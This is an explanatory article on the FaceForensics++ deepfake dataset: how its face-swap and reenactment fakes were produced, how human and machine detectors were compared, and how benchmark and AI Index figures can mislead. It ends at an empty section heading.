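# The FaceForensics++ deepfake benchmark and its comparison of human and machine detection

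## What FaceForensics++ contains and how its fakes were made

FaceForensics++ is a dataset of real and manipulated face videos, with a public test, that researchers use to train and compare deepfake detectors. A deepfake is a video or image in which software, usually based on deep learning, has replaced or altered a person's face, and a detector is a program that labels such material real or fake. Andreas Rössler, Justus Thies and Matthias Nießner of the Technical University of Munich built the dataset with Davide Cozzolino and Luisa Verdoliva of the University Federico II of Naples and Christian Riess of the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg. They presented it in *FaceForensics++* (Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2019), a paper at the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV). They also tested 204 people and several detectors on telling real frames from fake ones, and the best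 detector did far better than the people.

In *FaceForensics*, published a year earlier, the group (Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2018) complained that most forensic datasets were small because they had been made by hand. A large 2017 collection from the US standards agency NIST held 2,520 manipulated images but only 23 manipulated videos. Neural networks need far more examples than that. The shortage also made it hard to compare methods, since a detector that scores 95% on one team's fakes isn't necessarily better than one that scores 90% on another's.

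### Terms and measures

Face manipulations come in two main kinds. A face swap puts one person's face on another person's head. A reenactment keeps the person's identity but changes the facial expression, so that a newsreader's mouth can follow someone else's speech. In both cases, the target is the video the software alters, and the source is the video that supplies the new face or expression.

A detector learns from a training set of images labelled real or fake. Its developers use a smaller validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training, then score the finished detector on a test set it has never processed. They keep the sets separate because a network can memorise its training images.

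Accuracy is the share of all images, real and fake, that the detector labels correctly. Guessing gives 50% when half the images are fake, but the mix can flatter a bad detector. FaceForensics++ has roughly four fake frames for every real one, and a program that called everything fake would be right about 80% of the time on that mix. (Rössler and colleagues weighted their training images to correct for this.)

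Such a program would also label every real image fake. These false alarms matter more when fakes are rare. In *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset*, a Facebook paper, Dolhansky, Howes and colleagues (2019) suggested that social media might carry ten million unaltered videos for each deepfake. At that ratio, a detector with a false alarm rate of only 1% would flag 100,000 real videos for every deepfake. To account for this, they proposed a weighted precision: TP / (TP + αFP), where TP is the number of fakes caught, FP is the number of false alarms, and α is how many times more common real videos are in the wild than in the test. A detector that catches 90 fakes with one false alarm has an ordinary precision of 99%. With α at 100, the value they used, its weighted precision is 47%.

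Many later papers report AUC instead. Most detectors give each item a score for how fake it looks, and AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real item. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off between "real" and "fake", so it can be much higher than accuracy. If every fake scores 0.3 and every real item scores 0.1, the AUC is 1, but a detector with a cut-off of 0.5 would label everything real.

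### The source clips

The real part of the dataset consists of 1,000 clips totalling 509,914 frames. The clips come from 977 YouTube videos, according to the project's GitHub readme. The researchers searched YouTube-8M, a large labelled collection, for videos with tags such as "face", "newscaster" and "newsprogram", and searched YouTube itself using further tags like "interview" and "video blog". They downloaded only videos available at 480p or better. They then used a face detector to track the largest face from frame to frame, and kept sequences of at least 280 frames, which is about ten seconds at ordinary frame rates. Finally, they checked the clips by hand and removed those where something covered the face.

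FaceForensics++ selected its videos strictly because, in early experiments, the manipulation methods failed or left strong artefacts unless the target faced the camera almost directly. The software has to track a face before it can edit it, and tracking broke down when the head turned more than about 45 degrees or an object blocked the view. The videos also had to be long enough because every method except FaceSwap needs many frames of the target. For face swaps, FaceForensics++ paired videos by face size, gender and frame rate.

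This selection gave the forging software favourable material, so the fakes are better than the same tools would have produced from arbitrary footage. It also means that a score on FaceForensics++ measures detection only in videos of people talking to a camera. The dataset contains hardly any profiles, hands in front of the mouth, or short, badly framed clips of the kind common on social media.

### Four ways to fake a face

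All four methods take a source video and a target video and produce an altered version of the target. FaceForensics++ adapted them to run without a human operator, since thousands of videos were too many to tune by hand. FaceSwap and Face2Face use classical computer graphics, while DeepFakes and NeuralTextures train neural networks.

FaceSwap is the simplest method. It finds landmarks on the source face, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and uses them to cut out the face region. It then fits a 3D face template to those landmarks, changing the template's shape by mixing a set of standard deformations called blendshapes. It projects this model onto the target frame, adjusts it until the projected shape lines up with the target's landmarks, and covers it with the texture of the source face. Finally, it blends the edges and corrects the colour. It repeats these steps frame by frame until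 the shorter video ends, and needs only an ordinary processor.

DeepFakes, with a capital F, is the face-swapping method that spread through online forums and gave deepfakes in general their name. It relies on autoencoders, networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a short code and a decoder rebuilds the image from that code. *Celeb-DF* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2019), a paper on a rival dataset, explains that the method works because the two people share one encoder but have separate decoders. Sharing pushes the encoder towards what the two faces have in common, such as expression, while each decoder learns what one person looks like.

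Let E be the shared encoder, S the source person's decoder and T the target person's. Training adjusts the networks until S(E(s)) is close to s for every picture s of the source, and T(E(t)) is close to t for every picture t of the target. To make the fake, the program computes S(E(t)) for a picture t of the target. The encoder captures the target's expression, and the source's decoder produces the source's face with that expression. The program then blends the result into the frame with Poisson image editing, which hides the seams.

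For FaceForensics++, the networks worked on faces of 64 by 64 pixels and trained for 200,000 rounds on each pair of videos. Because this took so much computing, the researchers also published the trained models so that others could make more fakes of the same people. They used an open-source program called faceswap, which is different from the FaceSwap method above.

Face2Face, a reenactment method, builds a provisional 3D model of a person's face from the first frames of a video, then refines it with the frames where the head turns furthest left and furthest right. In the original system, a person picked these left and right frames. The program then works out the expression, head position and lighting in each frame. It represents the expression as 76 blendshape coefficients, which specify how far to apply each standard deformation of the face. It copies these coefficients from each source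 frame into the target's model and renders the target's face again. This changes the target's expression but keeps the identity, pose and lighting. Rössler and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the method fills in the inside of the mouth from images in the target's own video, so the result is distorted if that video lacks a suitable mouth shape.

NeuralTextures also does reenactment, but learns the rendering. An ordinary texture is a flat picture that a graphics program wraps around a 3D shape. A neural texture also wraps around the shape, but each point holds a set of learned numbers (16 here) instead of a colour, and a second network turns those numbers into an image. Both parts train together on the original footage of the target. Training rewards output that is close to the real frames and, with a much smaller weight, output that fools an adversary network trained to distinguish it from real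 images. Face2Face's tracker supplies the geometry. The researchers altered only the mouth region, because the rendering network would have needed extra input to handle eye movements. They trained three models for each manipulation and picked the best-looking one by eye, a step the paper does not describe for the other methods.

### What came out

The result was 4,000 fake videos, one per method for each of the 1,000 clips, with more than 1.8 million fake frames. Adding up the counts that Rössler and colleagues give for each method yields the following:

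| Method | What it changes | How it makes the fake | Fake frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceSwap | Identity | Fits a 3D template to landmarks | 405,692 |
| DeepFakes | Identity | Exchanges autoencoder decoders | 509,109 |
| Face2Face | Expression | Transfers 76 expression coefficients | 509,124 |
| NeuralTextures | Expression, mouth only | Learns a texture and a renderer | 406,136 |

FaceSwap and NeuralTextures have fewer frames because their output videos stop when the shorter of the two input videos ends. Each fake comes with masks that show which pixels the software changed, so researchers can train programs to locate a manipulation as well as detect it. The dataset has a fixed split of 720 videos for training, 140 for validation and 140 for testing.

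They then saved the material at three quality levels. Raw has no added compression. HQ uses the common video format H.264 at setting 23, which leaves the picture looking almost unchanged, and LQ uses setting 40, which visibly degrades it. H.264 saves space by rounding off fine detail, which contains many traces of manipulation. Social networks compress uploaded videos, so a detector that works only on pristine files would be of little use there. Even the raw versions had already lost some detail, because the clips came from YouTube, which compresses uploads.

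Li and colleagues criticised the visual quality of the deepfake datasets of the time, including the DeepFakes part of FaceForensics++. They pointed to blurry faces, visible seams, mismatched colours and visible parts of the original face, and argued that high detection scores on such videos might have little relevance to the fakes that circulate online. They were promoting their own dataset, but the 64-pixel faces do support their complaint about blur.

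### Three versions

Figures for FaceForensics++ differ between sources partly because the work appeared in stages. The 2018 FaceForensics dataset had 1,004 videos and about half a million manipulated frames, all made with Face2Face. The first preprint of *FaceForensics++* (January 2019) added FaceSwap and DeepFakes, for a total of more than 1.5 million images, and reported a smaller user study with 143 participants. The final paper added NeuralTextures and raised the total to 1.8 million. Some copies online still carry the January text, so a source that mentions three methods or 143 participants is probably quoting the older version.

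In July 2020, the team again expanded the dataset, adding FaceShifter fakes of all 1,000 clips. FaceShifter is a face-swapping method from other researchers that works better on partly covered faces. The 2019 results do not include these fakes.

### Google's addition, and the matter of consent

On 24 September 2019, Google announced its own contribution in *Contributing Data to Deepfake Detection Research*. Dufour and Gully (2019) wrote that Google and its sister company Jigsaw had spent a year filming paid, consenting actors in a variety of scenes. The companies picked pairs of actors at random and used unnamed, publicly available deepfake methods to swap one actor's face onto the other's head. Li and colleagues counted 28 actors, 363 real videos and 3,068 fakes in the dataset. Google also disclosed that it co-sponsored the FaceForensics benchmark.

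It is more accurate to say that Google's videos are distributed alongside FaceForensics++, although Google described them as part of the benchmark and some later papers list them that way. On their project page, Rössler and colleagues call the videos a donation that they host, and the same request form and download script give access to both collections. The images in the user study came from the test portion of the original 1,000 clips and their four kinds of fakes, so the 204 participants saw none of Google's actors.

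Dufour and Gully promised, "we'll add to this dataset as deepfake technology evolves over time". There is no sign that Google did. The project's changelog records Google's original contribution and no later one, and the index entry in Ecosyste.ms' *Github of the FaceForensics dataset* shows the same list after the repository's December 2022 update. *FakeI2V-Bench* (2026), a detector comparison from August, gives 363 real and 3,068 fake videos, the same counts as in 2019. So does *Paired Geometric Supervision for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2026), which used all the available Google data in November.

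Unlike the actors, the people in the YouTube clips had not agreed to be included. Dolhansky and colleagues marked FaceForensics++ "N" for participants' consent and Google's set "Y". *KoDF* (2021), which introduced a Korean deepfake dataset, also described the YouTube footage as collected "without explicit consent". Both papers were promoting their own datasets of consenting participants, but nothing in Rössler and colleagues' account contradicts them. It describes searching for, downloading and screening videos, but does not mention asking permission. *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021) found that university groups tended to take real videos from YouTube or existing collections while companies paid actors, a difference that probably has a lot to do with budgets.

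The Technical University of Munich's terms of use for *FaceForensics, FaceForensics++, and DeepFakes Detection Dataset* restrict the material to non-commercial research and education. The university does not guarantee that the material is free of rights infringements, and it holds each researcher responsible for any claims, including those over copyrighted footage. None of the seven clauses mentions the people in the videos, whose faces continue to appear in new fakes. For *RLDF*, Reddy and Das (2026) ran eight more face-swapping methods on FaceForensics++ footage and produced over two million more manipulated images.

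## How people and detectors were compared, and what the numbers show

Rössler and colleagues had both people and software label single still frames from the dataset's test videos as real or fake.

### The user study

The 204 participants were mostly university students of computer science. After a short introduction, each judged 60 images, for a total of 12,240 decisions. Half the images were real and half came from the four manipulation methods, in a mix of raw, HQ and LQ versions. Each image stayed on the screen for 2, 4 or 6 seconds, chosen at random. The question "real or fake?" appeared only after the image had disappeared, so participants gained nothing by rushing.

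According to the figures Rössler and colleagues list for each device, the 99 people on desktop computers were right about 70.5% of the time on raw images, and the 105 on phones about 66.6%. On LQ images, the two groups were less than a percentage point apart. That makes sense if a small screen mostly hides fine flaws, since heavy compression has already removed many of those from LQ images.

Rössler and colleagues had run two smaller versions first. In their 2018 paper, they showed 14 students Face2Face fakes and real images for three seconds each. Accuracy was 68.71% without compression, 62.00% with light compression and exactly 50% with heavy compression, though the last figure comes from only 280 judgements. The earlier preprint of *FaceForensics++*, which had no NeuralTextures fakes, reported corresponding accuracies of 72%, 71% and 61%. The final scores are a little lower, probably because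 NeuralTextures was the method people found hardest.

### The detectors

The software tracks the face through the video, crops a region 1.3 times the size of the face, and feeds the crop to a neural network that labels it real or fake. The best network was XceptionNet, a general-purpose image classifier that passes an image through many layers of small learned filters. It had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, so it started with useful filters for edges, textures and shapes.

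Rössler and colleagues adapted it by replacing its last layer with one that has two outputs, real and fake. They trained the new layer alone for three passes through the data, then the whole network for 15 more, and kept the version with the best validation accuracy. They trained separate networks for raw, HQ and LQ images.

They compared it with five rivals, most of which came from general image forensics:

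- Steganalysis features, the only hand-crafted method, came from research on detecting messages hidden in images. A filter strips the picture down to small differences between neighbouring pixels. The program then counts how often certain patterns of four values occur, and a simple linear classifier sorts the resulting 162 numbers into real and fake.
- Cozzolino and colleagues had rebuilt the same idea as a neural network that can adjust its own filters.
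- Bayar and Stamm's network has a special first layer that suppresses the content of the picture and leaves the low-level traces.
- Rahmouni and colleagues designed theirs to tell computer graphics from photographs, using the mean, variance, maximum and minimum of its filter outputs.
- MesoNet is a small network built specifically for fake faces.

Pixel statistics work very well for detecting fakes in raw images, because an edited face has slightly different noise from the camera footage around it. H.264 compression rounds off these differences in both real and fake frames. Afchar, Nozick and colleagues (2018) gave this as their reason for avoiding noise analysis in *MesoNet*. Their network instead uses details coarser than pixel noise but finer than the overall meaning of the picture, and it has only about 28,000 adjustable parameters.

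XceptionNet isn't immune either. Aliyev and Rustamov (2026), in *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result*, trained it on HQ video and found that its AUC fell by 12.8 points when they tested it on LQ. Much of that loss seems avoidable. A smaller network that they trained on six quality levels at once reached an AUC of 0.9565 on LQ. (They averaged scores over 32 frames of each video, so this isn't comparable with the single-frame accuracies below.)

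### The scores

These are the percentages of images that people and each detector labelled correctly:

| | Raw | HQ | LQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68.69 | 66.57 | 58.73 |
| XceptionNet, cropped face | 99.26 | 95.73 | 81.00 |
| XceptionNet, whole frame | 82.01 | 74.78 | 70.52 |
| MesoNet | 95.23 | 83.10 | 70.47 |
| Bayar and Stamm | 98.74 | 82.97 | 66.84 |
| Rahmouni and colleagues | 97.03 | 79.08 | 61.18 |
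| Cozzolino and colleagues | 98.57 | 78.45 | 58.69 |
| Steganalysis features | 97.63 | 70.97 | 55.98 |

XceptionNet was more accurate than people at every quality level, but its lead shrank from about 31 percentage points on raw images to 29 on HQ images and 22 on the heavily compressed LQ images. People made about 42 times as many errors as XceptionNet on raw images, but only about 8 times as many on HQ and twice as many on LQ.

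The best detector beat people at all three quality levels, but not every detector did. On raw images, every detector that worked on face crops scored above 95%. On LQ, the steganalysis features did worse than people, and the network by Cozzolino and colleagues did no better.

Later detectors have done better on the LQ test images. *Curvelet-Based Frequency-Aware Feature Enhancement for Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports 89.93% for its own method and 90.43% for F3-Net, a 2020 detector that analyses image frequencies. It also reports 86.86% for XceptionNet, almost six points above the 2019 paper's figure, so some of the gain may come from a different set-up. *Detecting Deepfakes with Multivariate Soft Blending and CLIP-based Image-Text Alignment* (2026) reports 100% on both HQ and LQ. Even F3-Net's result would be about 32 points above the human score of 58.73%. The narrow gap on LQ seems to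 reflect the limits of 2019 detectors rather than a fixed limit on what software can recover from compressed images.

### The LQ result, method by method

The averages hide large differences between the kinds of image. On LQ, people and XceptionNet labelled these percentages of each kind correctly:

| Kind of image | Weight in the average | People | XceptionNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 1/2 | 62.06 | 75.27 |
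| DeepFakes | 1/8 | 73.18 | 93.36 |
| Face2Face | 1/8 | 43.86 | 88.09 |
| FaceSwap | 1/8 | 64.26 | 87.42 |
| NeuralTextures | 1/8 | 39.07 | 78.06 |

Real images make up half the test, and the four methods share the other half equally, so each method counts for one eighth. For XceptionNet, the sum is

75.27/2 + (93.36 + 88.09 + 87.42 + 78.06)/8 = 37.64 + 43.37 = 81.00,

allowing for rounding, which is exactly the published score. For people, it is

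62.06/2 + (73.18 + 43.86 + 64.26 + 39.07)/8 = 31.03 + 27.55 = 58.58.

The published figure is 58.73. Random selection would produce a small difference like this if it gave participants slightly uneven numbers of each kind of image. The calculation also confirms that the human and machine averages use the same mix of real and fake images, so they can be compared fairly.

On LQ images, XceptionNet's lead over people was largest for the two reenactment methods, at 44 points for Face2Face and 39 for NeuralTextures. It was 20 to 23 points for face swaps and 13 for real images. XceptionNet labelled about a quarter of real LQ images fake, compared with 0.4% of real raw images. People labelled 38% of the real LQ images fake.

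### Why people missed NeuralTextures

On raw images, people caught only 32.28% of NeuralTextures fakes, below the 50% expected from random guessing. They also labelled 21.81% of the real raw images as fake, so they were still somewhat more likely to suspect a NeuralTextures frame than a real one.

The low score comes largely from a habit of answering "real". Participants gave that answer for about 60% of the raw images, although only half were real. *SynthForensics* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people default to "real" when they are unsure. Accuracy on fakes that nobody can spot should therefore be about 22%, the rate at which participants called real images fake, rather than 50%.

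The fakes were so hard to spot because everything except the mouth comes from the original footage, and a viewer who has never seen the original frame has no reason to doubt the expression. Rössler and colleagues similarly note that both reenactment methods leave only subtle visual flaws and do not strikingly change what the picture shows. By contrast, a face swap has to fit one person's face onto another person's head, and people caught more than three quarters of the raw ones.

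Heavy compression apparently made real and fake frames harder for people to tell apart. They caught more NeuralTextures fakes on LQ images (39.07%) than on raw ones, but their false alarms on real images rose even more, to 37.94%, so the gap between the two rates shrank from about ten points to one. If the three quality levels came up equally often, each NeuralTextures score is based on roughly 510 judgements and has a margin of error of about four points either way, so a one-point gap is indistinguishable from guessing. People had not simply become more suspicious of everything, because they flagged fewer fakes from the other three methods on LQ than on raw.

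NeuralTextures was also the hardest method for the software. Even when Rössler and colleagues trained XceptionNet on this method alone, it reached only 82.11% on LQ, compared with 92% to 94% for the others. They attribute this to the variety of its flaws, which differ from video to video because NeuralTextures trains a new model for each manipulation. DeepFakes also trains a model for each pair of people, but it then blends every face in the same way, which leaves more consistent traces. MesoNet caught only 44.81% of NeuralTextures fakes on LQ because, much as people did, it labelled most images, real and fake, as real.

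### Training

The comparison favoured the detector in several ways, most of all in training. XceptionNet learned from 720 real clips and the fakes that four methods had made from them. At 270 frames per video, that is close to a million labelled examples. It had not seen the test videos before, but the fakes among them were made with the same four methods. People got a short introduction, and the paper mentions no practice round or feedback.

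In a side experiment, Rössler and colleagues trained the network to sort images into five classes, one for real images and one for each of the four methods. Guessing would give about 20% accuracy. The network reached 99.03% on raw, 95.42% on HQ and 80.49% on LQ, almost the same as its scores for telling real from fake. This suggests it had learned to recognise the traces of each method, not only a general sign of fakery.

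They also retrained the detector on fewer videos:

| Training videos | Raw | HQ | LQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92.81 | 67.71 | 60.55 |
| 50 | 95.89 | 82.89 | 65.76 |
| 100 | 97.54 | 87.19 | 66.81 |
| 300 | 98.88 | 92.65 | 76.01 |
| 720 (full set) | 99.26 | 95.73 | 81.00 |
| People, for comparison | 68.69 | 66.57 | 58.73 |

When trained on only 10 videos, XceptionNet was barely better than people on compressed images, leading by about one point on HQ and two on LQ. Nearly all of its eventual lead on these images came from further training data. On raw images, 10 videos were enough for a lead of 24 points. I think this is because uncompressed fakes carry clear pixel-level traces that a network learns quickly and people can't see, while the traces that survive compression are fainter and take many examples to learn.

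The comparison is still useful for a website deciding whether to rely on its users or run a detector, because that is a choice between untrained people and trained software. But we can't tell from the study how well people would do after practising on thousands of labelled fakes.

### Time, cropping and motion

Rössler and colleagues showed people each image for 2, 4 or 6 seconds to imitate social media, where people spend only a few seconds on each picture. They found no significant difference between the three limits, so they averaged the results. A few more seconds are therefore unlikely to have closed the gap between people and detectors, but the study didn't test what people could do with a minute and the chance to zoom in.

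Cropping probably mattered more. When Rössler and colleagues gave XceptionNet the whole frame, shrunk to the network's input size, it scored 82.01%, 74.78% and 70.52%, which reduced its lead over people to 13, 8 and 12 points. Much of its advantage therefore depended on a face tracker, which located the face so that the crop could preserve its detail.

People did much better on cropped images in a later study. In *OpenForensics*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) showed 200 people cropped images of heads from FaceForensics++ and other datasets, half real and half fake. Accuracy on FaceForensics++ was 82.0%, about 13 points above the best human average in 2019. The cropping may have helped, but 80 of the participants were deepfake researchers, and Le and colleagues describe no time limit. The experts caught more fakes than the other participants, but they also mistook real FaceForensics++ faces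 for fakes when the image quality was poor.

The most serious objection is that the 2019 study used still images, while people normally see deepfakes as videos. Fox, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of motion almost directly in *VideoForensicsHQ*. They showed 39 videos, including 13 NeuralTextures fakes from FaceForensics++, to 61 people, mostly computer scientists who knew little about face manipulation. Viewers flagged 85.7% of those fakes, compared with about 32% for raw stills in the 2019 study. They flagged only 15.0% of the real videos, so they weren't just more suspicious. Viewers mentioned flaws inside the mouth, unnatural eye and lip movements, brief glitches, and lips out of sync with the sound.

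Other things changed besides motion. The viewers evidently had sound too, and two thirds of the videos were fake. The sample was also small, at 13 clips. Fox and colleagues, like Le and colleagues, were presenting a new dataset with fakes meant to be harder to spot, so both groups had some interest in the older ones looking easy. Still, a jump from 32% to 86% is too large to dismiss.

The viewers were about 85% accurate on NeuralTextures, averaging the shares of fake and real videos they labelled correctly. On the same even mix of real and NeuralTextures images, XceptionNet's single-frame accuracy works out at about 99% on raw, 94% on HQ and 77% on LQ. So people watching video probably trail the detector on good-quality footage, but by much less than in the 2019 figures. The 2019 study doesn't show which does better on heavily compressed footage.

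## The hidden benchmark and how the AI Index tracked progress

Every user of the FaceForensics++ dataset has the test videos and their labels, so researchers can tune a detector to those videos, even without meaning to. Rössler and colleagues therefore also set up a benchmark with hidden labels.

The benchmark's organisers collected 1,000 further videos and altered some of them with the same four methods. They then resized and compressed the videos to imitate the processing on social networks, without disclosing the settings. From each video they picked one difficult frame by eye. The labels for these 1,000 images stay on the organisers' server, which scores the submissions. Each submitter gets one attempt every two weeks, which limits how much anyone can learn about the labels by trial and error.

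### XceptionNet's false alarms

XceptionNet, in the version trained on LQ video, labelled 70.10% of the hidden images correctly, compared with 81.00% of the LQ images in the ordinary test set. Rössler and colleagues give a percentage for each kind of image but not the number of images. These counts fit their percentages exactly:

| Kind of image | Images | Labelled correctly | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
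| DeepFakes | 110 | 106 | 96.36% |
| Face2Face | 137 | 119 | 86.86% |
| FaceSwap | 103 | 93 | 90.29% |
| NeuralTextures | 150 | 121 | 80.67% |
| Real | 500 | 262 | 52.40% |
| All | 1,000 | 701 | 70.10% |

XceptionNet caught 439 of the 500 fakes, but it also labelled 238 of the 500 real images fake. About 35% of the images it flagged were real.

The detector caught about the same share of fakes as on the LQ test set (88% against 87%), so the whole drop in accuracy came from real images. Rössler and colleagues attribute the drop to unfamiliar quality levels and failures of the face tracker. When the tracker found no face, their program labeled the image fake by default, so every tracking failure on a real image became a false alarm, while failures on fakes counted as correct detections. They don't report how often the tracker failed.

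The FaceForensics++ paper lists a human baseline among the benchmark's features, but the 204 participants judged images from the ordinary test set. Nobody measured how well people do on the hidden images. People might find them especially hard, since the researchers looked through the frames and chose difficult ones. The 70.10% score on the hidden images therefore can't be compared with the human scores of 59% to 69%.

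### The leaderboard

In July 2026, the top entry on the Technical University of Munich's *FaceForensics Benchmark* page, "DirechletEnsemble-Classifier", scored 97.3% overall. It missed 23 fakes and flagged 4 real images as fake. It correctly classified 38 more fakes and 234 more real images than XceptionNet, so most of the improvement since 2019 has come from fewer false alarms. The next two entries scored 94.1% and 94.0%, one image apart.

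These scores are hard to interpret because only 11 of the 109 entries come with a paper or a named author, and several of those are the 2019 baselines. The highest-scoring of the 11, at 80.9%, is by Nika Dogonadze and Jana Obernosterer, who made it for a course at the university. For the entries that scored higher, the site doesn't list the training data or how many attempts the makers needed.

The number of attempts matters because the two-week rule slows tuning but doesn't prevent it. Eight entries with "yjz" in their names, with totals from 62.9% to 87.6%, probably come from one person or team testing different versions. Anyone who keeps the best-scoring versions slowly fits a detector to these particular 1,000 images.

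The site also lists XceptionNet at 71.0%, but the class scores beside that figure add up to 70.1%, the number in the paper.

### The AI Index in 2021: a different contest

The AI Index, a Stanford University initiative, publishes a yearly report on progress in AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* charted the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest that Facebook ran with other companies and several universities, including those in Munich and Naples where most of the FaceForensics++ team worked. Some accounts mistakenly date the Index's FaceForensics++ chart to 2021.

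According to Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), the contest opened in December 2019 with $1 million in prizes and a training set of 115,000 videos. By the end of March 2020, 2,114 participants had submitted 35,109 models.

The contest scored them by log loss, which takes into account how confident a detector is as well as whether it is right. For each video, the detector gives a probability p that the video is fake. *DeeperForensics Challenge 2020 on Real-World Face Forgery Detection* (2021), a report on a later contest with a similar measure, writes out the formula:

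log loss = −(1/N) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

N is the number of videos, and y is 1 for a fake and 0 for a real video. Only one of the two terms counts for each video. If the detector gives a fake a 90% probability of being fake, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If it gives a real video the same probability, the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. A lower loss is better, and a detector that assigns every video a 50% probability of being fake scores ln 2, or about 0.69.

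The AI Index's chart shows the best log loss falling to 0.19 by late March 2020. At that point, entrants could see their scores only on the contest's public leaderboard. The organisers kept the videos used for scoring secret, but entrants could submit repeatedly and watch their scores change. *Adversarially robust deepfake media detection using fused convolutional neural network predictions* (2021) likewise gives 0.19207 for the "winning model" in a comparison with the public leaderboard.

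In April and May, the organisers ran the models on 10,000 videos that had not been used for the leaderboard. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) reports that the leaderboard's test set had 4,000 videos. The new set included real and fake clips from the internet, as well as make-up tutorials and paintings that might confuse a detector. The organisers also altered some videos with face filters, stray images and changes of frame rate, and used some alterations that the leaderboard videos didn't have.

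The best log loss on this set was 0.42798, more than twice the AI Index's figure, and tenth place scored 0.45149. The winner, Selim Seferbekov, had been fourth on the public leaderboard, and the other four prizewinners had been 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th.

Meta AI also reported accuracies of 82.56% for the best model on the public set and 65.18% for Seferbekov's winning model on the unseen videos. These figures seem to be the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a model gave to the right answer, rather than the share of videos it labelled correctly, which is how people often quote the second figure. Converting Seferbekov's log loss back into a probability gives e^(−0.42798) = 0.6518, which matches the reported accuracy to four digits. Reversing the conversion turns 82.56% into a log loss of 0.19, the figure in the AI Index's chart. Seferbekov's model may well have labelled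 more than 65.18% of the unseen videos correctly.

However one reads the percentages, the log loss more than doubled between the two sets. Part of the increase reflects harder videos, and part probably reflects selection, because the top of a leaderboard with thousands of entrants favours models that happen to suit its particular videos. The FaceForensics leaderboard could have the same problem, and it has no second, untouched test set to reveal it. Its 97.3% is therefore more comparable to the contest's public scores than to its final ones.

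### The AI Index in 2022: FaceForensics++

The FaceForensics++ chart appeared a year later, in the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022*. According to the report, the best systems correctly identified 69.9% of deepfakes in 2012 and 97.7% in 2021. Both figures are averages over the four manipulation methods.

The AI Index dated each score by the year researchers introduced the detection method, even if someone tested it on deepfakes much later. The 2012 score is for the steganalysis features that Jessica Fridrich and Jan Kodovský published that year, when nobody was testing deepfake detectors and the FaceForensics++ fakes didn't exist yet.

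The AI Index's appendix names the papers it drew on but doesn't specify which results it took from them. The arithmetic points to the hidden benchmark. There, the steganalysis detector caught 73.64% of DeepFakes, 73.72% of Face2Face, 68.93% of FaceSwap and 63.33% of NeuralTextures images, and

(73.64 + 73.72 + 68.93 + 63.33)/4 = 69.905.

None of the averages for this detector on the ordinary test set comes to 69.9.

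The AI Index defined accuracy on FaceForensics++ as the percentage of altered images that an algorithm correctly identifies. That definition leaves out false alarms, so a program that called every image fake would score 100%. The steganalysis detector scored 69.9% on this measure, but it recognised only 34% of the real images on the hidden benchmark and called the rest fake. Its total accuracy was 51.8%, barely better than guessing.

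Averaging the four fake-class scores in the same way for other entries on the leaderboard shows how misleading the measure can be:

| Entry | Fakes caught (average of four methods) | Real images recognised | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRTNet_formal_v2 | 96.2% | 6.6% | 51.4% |
| DirechletEnsemble-Classifier | 95.2% | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| XceptionNet | 88.5% | 52.4% | 70.1% |
| Steganalysis features | 69.9% | 34.0% | 51.8% |
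| MesoNet | 61.3% | 72.6% | 66.0% |

SRTNet_formal_v2 labels nearly everything fake, yet on this measure it beats the best detector on the leaderboard. MesoNet comes last, although its total accuracy is 14 points higher than that of the steganalysis features.

### Two ends of one line

The 97.7%, by contrast, is the average of four scores (99.47%, 99.98%, 98.27% and 93.25%) from *Detection of Deepfake Videos Using Long Distance Attention* (2021). The paper's detector compares distant parts of a face and looks for odd movements from one frame to the next. The researchers trained and tested it on each manipulation method in the dataset itself. They couldn't have run the full system on the hidden benchmark, which supplies only single frames.

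The same table in that paper repeats the steganalysis detector's four scores from the hidden benchmark, and the AI Index probably took the first and last points of its line from this table. If so, the line starts with an old method tested on deliberately difficult images that had gone through unknown processing, and ends with a new method tested on ordinary test footage. The measure seems to change too, because the 2021 paper describes its task as labelling videos real or fake, so its accuracy presumably covers real videos as well as fakes.

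The "2012" point on the chart could be much higher or lower depending on the choice of test and the image quality. When Rössler and colleagues trained the steganalysis features separately on each method, the features averaged 99.1% on raw images from the dataset's own test set, which is higher than the AI Index's figure for 2021. They averaged 77.1% on HQ images and 61.1% on LQ images.

Detectors improved over this period, as the results on compressed images show, but the rise of almost 28 points doesn't measure that improvement. The 2021 paper doesn't give the quality level for its four scores. If they are for HQ video, the gain over two years was almost nothing, because the 2019 XceptionNet had already averaged 97.5% under similar conditions. If they are for LQ video, the gain was about seven points over XceptionNet's average of 90.4%.

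### Celeb-DF

Alongside FaceForensics++, the AI Index charted progress on Celeb-DF, a rival dataset by Li and colleagues with 5,639 deepfakes made from 590 videos of celebrities. Researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China and Alibaba had the best score in 2021, an AUC of 76.9, on a scale where 50 is guessing. The AI Index noted that the top models did about 20 percentage points worse on Celeb-DF than on FaceForensics++, and suggested that Celeb-DF was harder.

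That comparison subtracts an AUC from an accuracy, which are different measures. It also seems to mix two kinds of training. *Detection of Deepfake Videos Using Long Distance Attention*, which the AI Index had used for its FaceForensics++ chart, reports an AUC of 99.87 on Celeb-DF, far above the supposed record of 76.9. When the detector was trained only on FaceForensics++, its AUC on Celeb-DF was 70.33. The AI Index's 76.9 is much closer to the second result, so it probably also comes from a detector trained on other footage. If so, the 20-point gap has more to do with unfamiliar videos than with Celeb-DF being harder.

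The AI Index still used Celeb-DF in its 2023 edition, according to *DeepFake Detection (AI Index, 2023)*, Baselight's copy of the underlying data. The copy describes Celeb-DF as one of the most challenging tests of deepfake detection at the time.

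## Whether machines still beat people on other videos

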